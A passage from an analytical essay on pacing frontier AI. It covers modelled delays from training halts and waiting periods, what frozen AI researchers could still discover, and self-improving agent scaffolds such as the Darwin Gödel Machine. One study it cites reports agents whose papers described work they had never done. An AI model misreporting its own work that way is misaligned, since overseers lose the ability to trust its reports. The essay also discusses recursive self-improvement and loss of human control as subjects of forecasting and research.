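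For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer waiting period for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. Unlike the pretraining delay, which holds up the creation of the new model, a waiting period lets the company create it on schedule and only delays its use in AI research.

### How much time the measures buy

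The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. The estimates refer to different milestones, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two of them. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

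*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's figures, which are medians of wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
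| Waiting period of 14 days | SAR | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 14 days | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 14 days | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | SAR | about 2 months | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | TED-AI | about 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60 days | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

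Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for the waiting periods rest on favourable assumptions. The figure for the 14-day period holds only if the period stays in force throughout the takeoff. For the 60-to-90-day period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal would cover only significantly more capable models.

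A waiting period delays SAR by about its own length and the later milestones by more, because slightly older AI researchers make slightly slower progress on their successors, which then start out less capable. Burtsev's scenarios show the same asymmetry for speedups, with feedback bringing the higher capability threshold forward by much more than the lower one. Each extra day of waiting adds less delay as the wait gets longer. In Gould and Bostock's results, the first 14 days of waiting add 2.6 days of delay each, and the next 46 add about 1.9 each.

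Gould and Bostock explain that the delays stay small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The mathematician Olle Häggström gets a higher figure by assuming that no progress happens during the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the loss of human control. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days, which he means as a generous upper bound and still finds hopelessly inadequate.

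Amodei sees the pretraining delay differently, writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). That can be true even if the modelled delay of two or three days is right, because he is concerned with Anthropic's place in a race. Parekh reports him saying that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can therefore erase a good part of Anthropic's lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

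A delay at one company can also slow the field less than it slows that company. In a version of Burtsev's model with several research groups, improvements pass between them, and the network can be self-amplifying even if no group would be on its own.

All the figures in the table come from one family of models. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent support. The model also recently underestimated the speed-up from AI. The project now interprets METR's findings as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

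A variant in *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how sensitive the dates are to how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a higher score on an experiment means that a model is really better. The variant assumes that this skill improves by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. At 3 standard deviations, the AI Futures Project's assumption for research judgement in general, it arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027. That difference is four times the largest delay in the table. The delays may be more stable than the dates, since each is a difference between two runs of the same forecasting model. But they also depend on how much better each new AI model is at research, and the project has just had to revise its view of that.

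### From six weeks to several years

Postponing a training run by 42 days sets progress back by only two or three days. Three features of the delay probably explain most of the difference.

First, the existing model is nearly as good a researcher during those six weeks as its successor would have been. If the successor would have made research 5% to 8% faster, the company needs only two to three extra days to catch up.

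The existing model can also keep improving through post-training, which the delay doesn't cover. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to reach a SAR fairly efficiently through post-training alone.

Methods keep improving while the training run waits. When Anthropic starts the run in January, it can use whatever its staff and their agents have found since November, so the resulting model should be somewhat better than the one it replaces. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period that allows the next model's training to continue, partly because delaying training lets unused discoveries accumulate at the company.

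The first of these reasons gets weaker as a halt goes on. After six weeks, the company is missing one slightly better model, but after three years it may be missing several generations, and its AI researchers would be much worse than the ones it could have had. Each day of a halt therefore prevents more progress than the day before.

The growth model gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. The table again sets T at 3 months and assumes that AI does all the research. During the halt the workforce is frozen. When the halt ends, everything that researchers found in the meantime takes effect at once, and the closed loop resumes. The last two columns show how much later the company reaches any given software level afterwards, compared with no halt.

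| Length of halt | Lasting delay, r = 1.2 | Lasting delay, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 9 days | 6 days |
| 1 year | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 years | 30 months | 26 months |

If r is 1.2, about a fifth of a six-week halt remains as lasting delay, compared with two thirds of a one-year halt and five sixths of a three-year halt. The real figures would be higher for this kind of halt, because a company needs months of training before it can benefit from its stored discoveries. Even without that correction, the model's delay for a six-week halt is about eight days, longer than Lifland's two or three. This is partly because the model allows no post-training during the halt, and partly because it starts with AI doing all the research, so a frozen workforce falls behind faster than Anthropic's would today.

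The small effect of Anthropic's delay is therefore poor evidence that a halt of several years would achieve little. But if Larsen and colleagues are right about today's pretrained models, a limit on pretraining alone might delay a SAR surprisingly little, even if it lasted for years, because a company could still reach one by post-training the models it has. A ban on all frontier training would stop that post-training too.

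## What frozen AI researchers can still discover

Research takes labour and experiment compute. The amount of AI labour depends on how many copies of the model are running, how fast they run and how capable they are. A ban on all frontier training freezes only capability, leaving aside what a better scaffold can add. A company can still run more copies, run them faster and give them more chips for experiments, so the first-order gains during a halt could be much larger than today's pace of research suggests.

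An AI's ability does matter. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. If a halt had frozen AI development at Opus 4.6, researchers would have gone without that 1.8-fold speed-up. More of the other research inputs might make up for that loss.

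### More copies of the same researcher

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple formula for how many AI researchers a company can run:

copies = A × K / c

Here K is the compute available for inference, c is the compute needed to run one copy, and A is the quality of the company's algorithms. In this model, every algorithmic advance raises the number of copies. During a halt, only advances that reduce the compute needed to run the existing AI would raise it.

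Engineers have several ways to make a model cheaper to run without training it. They can rewrite the code so that chips spend less time waiting for data from memory. They can also use a more compact number format. If each weight takes up 8 bits instead of 16, the weights need half the memory, and chips built for 8-bit arithmetic can do the work about twice as fast. Savings of this kind run out, because going from 16 bits to 4 saves a factor of four and leaves little more to cut. (Rounding the weights also changes them slightly, so a strict ban would have to specify whether a rounded model counts as a new one.)

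New chips raise K. A training halt doesn't close chip factories, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A frontier company could therefore expand by buying new chips or by taking a larger share of existing ones. It's less clear that it would want to, because companies buy chips partly to train bigger models, and investors might be less willing to pay for them during a long halt.

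A company can get extra research compute fastest by reusing the chips it was using for training. Whitfill and Wu cite a news report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. A company with that ratio could quadruple its research compute on the first day of a halt. But this is one report about one company, and Whitfill and Wu call the variable they base on it the coarsest in their data. A company that spent equally on training and research would only double its research compute. The gain would also be smaller under a pretraining limit, because the company would probably use some of the freed chips for post-training.

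### What ten times as many copies would achieve

Ten times as many copies don't produce ten times as much progress, because they all need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

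The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress. If labour grows but experiment compute stays fixed, ten times as many copies multiply the pace by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, and a hundred times as many multiply it by about 13.

The table applies the formula to a halt, assuming that AI does all the research and that the freed chips quadruple research compute.

| Change during the halt | Labour | Experiment compute | Pace of progress |
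|---|---|---|---|
| Freed chips all go to experiments | 1× | 4× | 1.9× |
| Inference becomes ten times cheaper | 10× | 1× | 3.5× |
| Freed chips expand both inputs | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| Freed chips expand both, and inference becomes ten times cheaper | 40× | 4× | 14× |

Each of these is a one-off step up in pace, after which the doublings of software efficiency get slower again.

The formula probably overstates the value of parallel copies. Redwood Research's post defines "4x serial labor acceleration" as AI help as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, which is worth more than having four times as many employees. A researcher who works ten times as fast can read one result before planning the next experiment, whereas ten researchers at normal speed have to plan in parallel and will sometimes duplicate work. Copies of a frozen model also share weights, so they probably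 tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same mistakes.

Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising total research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1, but they don't estimate λ. If it were 0.7, for example, the 3.5-fold gain from ten times the copies would shrink to 2.4-fold. The company can avoid some of this penalty by using cheaper inference to make each copy faster instead of running more copies.

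### The feedback loop through inference

Unlike a delivery of new chips, cheaper inference can come from the AI researchers' own work. It therefore drives the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues model in their appendix, and a training halt would leave that loop running.

Greenblatt's exponents give a rough estimate of this loop's strength. Suppose a share s of all software progress, on a logarithmic scale, reduces the compute needed to run the frozen model. The number of copies then grows as A^s, where A is now the software level from the growth model, and research output grows as A^(0.55s). The applied share f is therefore 0.55 × s, and growth runs away only if r × f exceeds 1.

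If the returns to research r are 1.2, that can't happen even if every discovery makes inference cheaper. If r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, it happens once about half of all software progress goes into making inference cheaper. That share seems hard to sustain, because savings such as compact number formats soon run out.

Many experiments consist largely of running models, for instance to see how well they do on a set of tasks. More efficient inference would reduce the compute these experiments need, which makes the loop stronger. If all experiments were like this, f would equal s, and with r at 1.2 the threshold would be 83% of software progress. Experiments that train small models would benefit much less from more efficient inference.

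### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat, however scarce the chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits total output. Greenblatt's formula has a σ of exactly 1.

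Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with two models, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, σ is 2.58, so labour is a good substitute for compute. In their second model, it is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

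The two models use different measures of compute. The baseline uses raw compute, which became far cheaper relative to wages over the period. Companies responded by using much more of it per employee, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. The second model uses the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company could afford. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if labor couldn't replace the experiments.

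Neither estimate is solid. The baseline has the better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely. The second estimate assumes that research compute was always one third of training compute. This amounts to holding the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

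The next table shows how much depends on the answer. It uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, holds experiment compute fixed, and varies only σ.

| σ | Progress with 10× the copies | Progress with 100× the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.1× | 41× |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 3.5× | 13× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is well below 1, adding copies soon stops helping, but a halt would also have less to prevent. Whitfill and Wu show that in this case even the ordinary loop can't run away on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

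A halt would also create conditions that the second model's historical data doesn't cover. Frontier models would stop growing, so frontier-size experiments would stop needing more compute, and a company with freed chips could run many more of them. But an experiment near the size of a frontier model is a large training run, which the ban may well forbid. If research needs such experiments, a halt that forbids them could nearly stop progress, however many copies the company runs.

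Forecasts of AI progress under slower compute growth face the same uncertainty. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. They derive that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too. But the model's assumptions rule out a software-only explosion, so we can't use its forecasts to judge whether a large enough AI workforce could replace the missing compute.

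### How much of the recent acceleration came from AI

The best available evidence on what today's AI researchers add is METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, and the main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

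Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Even so, the result surprised people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

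Lifland and colleagues base their estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. They stress that a speed-up of that size is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to become about 2.6 times as productive to speed up progress that much with experiment compute fixed.

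But experiment compute probably wasn't fixed, which is the basis of Tadepalli's reply. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that excludes experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them K times the compute. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and AI labour supplies only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, 36% to experiment compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes. If the pace has doubled, AI labour alone would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.36.

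This reply's main weakness is its assumption that Anthropic could get more compute at a constant price. If extra chips become expensive fast enough, the company will add fewer of them, and more of the credit goes back to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which would mean that Anthropic made less than a third of the ideal increase. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that constantly reviews its compute allocation. One of Anthropic's researchers also described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that compute was worth adding.

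Part of the disagreement is about how much credit to give AI. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made them more useful, it would be fair to credit AI with the whole effect. But predicting the effect of a halt requires separating AI help from added chips, because a halt holds AI help at its current level while freeing chips for research. Those chips add compute, the input that Tadepalli thinks METR overlooked. On this view, a halt that doesn't restrict research compute could speed up research at first. Tadepalli draws a related conclusion, that the result favours regulations that restrict R&D compute.

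We can use these figures to roughly estimate what a company might discover in a one-year halt. Suppose that software efficiency historically tripled each year and was improving at twice that pace when the halt began, and that r is 1.2. The software level, which measures known methods whether or not they are in use, then reaches the following values.

| Use of the freed chips | Research effort | Software level after one year |
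|---|---|---|
| None go to research | 1× | 3.5 |
| Experiment compute quadruples | 1.9× | 5.9 |
| Experiment compute and labour both quadruple | 4× | 13 |

The first figure is well below the ninefold gain implied by the starting pace because research effort stays constant. The third is probably too high for today's agents, since it assumes that four times the copies provide four times the labour, while people still direct most of the work. A range of about 3 to 13 seems reasonable under these assumptions, though a different r would shift it. The range also assumes that researchers can keep making discoveries at the usual rate without large training runs.

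### What researchers can find without large training runs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested that assumption on past discoveries. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total computing operations (FLOP) that the original paper's experiments used and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

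Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design almost all current language models are based on, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP. Most of these were better ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check the results without training a whole model. Some needed a lot of hardware for a short time, because a method for spreading work across many chips is hard to test on a few.

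Barnett then asked how many innovations various compute caps would have blocked. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would have blocked only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s, a common AI chip. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These caps are much tighter than a training halt, which would restrict frontier runs but not ordinary experiments. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop new ones has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which is still only 1% to 10% of the compute used in 2025's frontier training runs. So a halt would probably allow the initial experiments behind most innovations of the kind Barnett studied.

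The study counts only the experiments in the published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work each innovation built on, and later tests of whether the innovation still helped in large models. But researchers under a cap would presumably use their compute more carefully than these researchers did.

A study on Epoch's site seems to support the opposite conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a team at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted innovations by whether they help at every scale or only at a large one. The team tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth of the original's size, and measured how much extra compute the model would need to reach the same loss without each innovation.

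Three innovations that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. Josephson compares this with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more from innovations that depend on scale, above all the transformer. He estimates that scale-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical improvement. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is a more modest example of a scale-dependent innovation. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, where memory was hardly a problem, so its benefits became obvious only as models grew.

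Barnett's and Josephson's findings can both be true, as the transformer shows. Barnett found that its inventors could develop it on eight chips, while Josephson argues that most of its value appeared only when other people trained much larger models with it. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whereas Josephson weights them by how much they helped, so half of all innovations could need little compute even if nearly all the benefit comes from a few that need a lot.

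Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can recognise valuable innovations by extrapolating from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now run near frontier scale. Josephson replies that what frontier companies now call a small experiment can use hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects that depend on scale. This reply weakens the case that a halt would stop discovery, because a ban on frontier runs would still allow experiments of that size. It is a stronger argument for caps as tight as the ones Barnett considered.

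Josephson's 99% is also uncertain. His team's model was small, and the team classified innovations partly by reading the literature, without testing them at several scales. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances it found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the figure is almost entirely about one invention.

More recent work at Epoch AI supports part of Josephson's argument, though. It suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from applying a few scale-dependent changes to ever larger models. If so, some of the progress that looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from the growth of training runs, which a halt would stop. The same work suggests that most software progress may be due to better data, which neither Barnett nor Josephson examined closely. Researchers can test some data improvements on small models, but nobody seems to know how much of the benefit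 carries over to larger ones. Estimates of software progress can change by close to a factor of ten when some of their assumptions are relaxed, so the threefold yearly gain behind the one-year estimate could be far off.

Some of the research that least needs large training runs would also help a frozen model immediately. For example, engineers can check a faster way of doing the same calculation by running the existing model and comparing outputs. Inference efficiency should therefore be among the easiest things to keep improving during a halt, which is a reason to take the loop through inference seriously even if it is too weak to cause runaway improvement.

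### Whether the agents can choose what to look for

The calculations so far treat AI labour as a quantity that a company can multiply. But if an agent can't do a certain kind of research at all, a thousand copies may not be able to do it either.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, released in August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how well people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data expects. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate GPU credits to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results.

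Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments over hundreds of hours of GPU time and fixing almost every technical fault without help. Nine of eleven collaborators on the study had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but they did better than that. The agents also proposed hypotheses much like those of the original authors.

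They then rejected those hypotheses too quickly, based on small or artificial datasets. In the run on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never rethought the approach. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

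Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though they could have used it to run more copies of themselves or explore for longer. Cheaper inference wouldn't have helped these two runs much, so the formula's 3.5-fold gain from ten times the copies probably doesn't apply to open-ended research at this level of ability. The formula fits better where agents can use a score to tell which attempts worked.

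Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

Other tests have included newer models in the meantime, and the results are similar:

- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave recent frontier models the chance to find a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.
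- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. None of the 135 submissions met all of the scientists' conditions.
- Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a November benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents had 12 hours and access to H100s, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

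*Into the Unknown* was mostly about natural science, and 114 of the submissions failed a basic integrity check, often because they described work that the agent had never done. It still shows some improvement. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for Opus 5.5, although its lead is somewhat suspect because it was also the automated judge. The newest public models also fall short in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on real tasks from Epoch, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

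So newer models don't seem to have overtaken the August result. A halt that began now would freeze AI researchers that are excellent at engineering and at improving a measurable score, but poor at judging which line of research deserves another week. People would have to keep making those judgements, and a halt wouldn't give a company more people to make them.

How much this would hold back discovery depends on what frontier research consists of. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it is open-ended and how much is steady improvement on well-specified objectives. If most of it is steady improvement, agents frozen at today's level could already do a large part of the work, and extra copies and freed chips would raise output by roughly the amounts in the tables. If progress depends mainly on a few new ideas, the number of good human researchers will limit it during a halt,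 and the gains will be closer to the bottom of the range.

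## Improving the software around a frozen model

Today's agents may choose research directions badly, but they write code well, and much of an agent's scaffold is code. An agent can therefore rewrite its own tools, prompts and workflow. If that makes it a better researcher, the self-improvement loop resumes without any change to the weights. This is the strongest objection to the claim that a training halt stops AI agents from improving as researchers.

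Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) make the objection precise in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. An agent can reach only certain changes to the program it is working on. Repeated revision brings diminishing gains while that set of changes stays the same, but a new scaffold may enlarge it. In their example, an agent writes and saves a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check fixes it could not check before, even though the model is unchanged.

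They also assume that the weights limit the quality any scaffold can reach. If so, a system with frozen weights must eventually level off, though it may not slow down steadily first, and the limit could be high or low. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The proof also requires quality to have a maximum, such as 100% of tests passed, and research may not have one. The argument therefore gives a reason to look for levelling off, but only experiments can show how far scaffolds can take a frozen model.

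### How an agent rewrites itself

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. They wrote a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, then ran it on its own code. In 2025, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues presented the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which both solves coding problems and edits its own code.

The best-documented early experiment is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Their system replaces the proof with a test. Each round has five steps:

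1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and can become a parent.

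Weak agents stay in the archive too, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

The first agent was deliberately simple, with a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes to the agents' code. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with the agents using OpenAI's o3-mini for the exercises. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

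The system had some outside help from a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which proposed the improvements and had access to the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and found no sign of memorised answers. The archive also mattered a lot. On SWE-bench, a version that always built on the best agent so far, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does, reached only 39.7%, and one that kept only the latest agent reached 23%.

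### Stronger systems in 2026

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's coding score is a poor predictor of whether it will produce good descendants. Their system therefore chooses parents by how well all of an agent's descendants have done.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps that method and gives the agent better evidence about its own faults. Before editing itself, the agent can compare its behaviour on several tasks, or compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and allowed 24 rewrites and 200 task evaluations.

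On Polyglot, the Mendel agent rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same start. The run took 40 hours on eight H100 chips. On SWE-bench, the Mendel agent rose from 68.3% to 78.3% and the Huxley agent to 73.3%. That test had only 60 tasks, so the Mendel agent solved six more than it did at the start and three more than the Huxley agent. The Polyglot result is much more reliable, since the Mendel agent also scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 exercises.

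If these gains came from quirks of one model, they would disappear when another model used the same scaffold. Mostly they didn't:

| Scaffold | New model | Benchmark | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin, evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
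| Darwin, evolved with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Mendel, evolved with Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Mendel, evolved with Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 45.0% | 75.0% |

So a company could search for scaffolds with a cheap model and use them with its best one. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far worse than the small Qwen model in the original scaffold, which suggests that the scaffold suited it badly. Part of its 30-point gain, among the largest, may come from fixing that mismatch.

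### Whether a better agent is a better improver

A higher task score isn't enough to restart the loop. The improved agent must also be better at finding the next improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents make better changes in the Darwin experiment by having the original crude agent write every change, even as its descendants improved. SWE-bench performance still rose from 20% to 39%, so about two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not require improved agents to write the changes. The remaining 11 points are evidence that better agents did make better changes, and so is the share of new agents that could still edit code, 51% with self-improvement and 33% without. But the full system cost more than twice as much to run as this control, and the paper reports repeat runs only for the Polyglot benchmark.

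In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test. Each of their agents has one part that does the task and another that rewrites both the first part and itself. They first let the system improve at predicting whether conferences would accept AI papers and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Then they froze the evolved rewriting part, so that it could no longer change itself, and used it to improve an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

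After 50 rounds, the grader's accuracy had risen by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original rewriter, the median gain was zero. When the team transferred only the evolved rewriter, the gain was 0.62, compared with 0.10 when they transferred only the part that did the earlier tasks. The evolved rewriter had added a record of past scores and a written memory of which changes had worked, and these were useful for the new job too.

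This is the best evidence that a frozen model can become a better improver, but it has two weaknesses. The initial grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing the formatting. The advantage also faded: the version with the evolved start improved faster at first, but after both versions had rewritten themselves for 200 more rounds, it scored 0.64 and the other 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

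Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, give a reason to expect weak feedback. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) They had seven models write scaffold updates for the same set of agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers' updates differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Updates from Qwen3.5-9B, a very small model, helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. If a far more capable model writes barely better updates, a somewhat better scaffold around the same model probably won't improve its updates much either.

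That inference may not apply to every kind of scaffold. Lin and colleagues let the models edit prompts, memories and stored skills, but not the agent's code. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment that gave models more freedom by letting them design their own improvement process. A frontier model's process beat standard methods, but a medium model's did worse than those methods.

Even a clear gain in the ability to make improvements would not show that progress will accelerate. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a large gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner, because checking the changes may take more effort each time.

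### Where the gains level off

Nobody has found a general point at which scaffold gains stop. The Darwin run ended after 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept improving. The best clue is how much an already good scaffold improves.

The hyperagents experiment included such a case, in which the team replaced the crude starting grader with one that other researchers had designed by hand. After 200 rounds, its accuracy on the full grading benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, which is a real improvement but far smaller than the jump from a broken grader to a working one.

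Lin and colleagues' results fit this pattern among the stronger models. Updates to stored skills raised Qwen3-235B's score on SWE-bench by 19.3 points, but raised the stronger Opus 4.6's score by only 2.6. Opus already scored near the top of the benchmark, so the test may understate how much the scaffold could help it. The weaker Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve but gained only 4.4 points, because it often failed to open the stored skills or stopped following them partway through a task.

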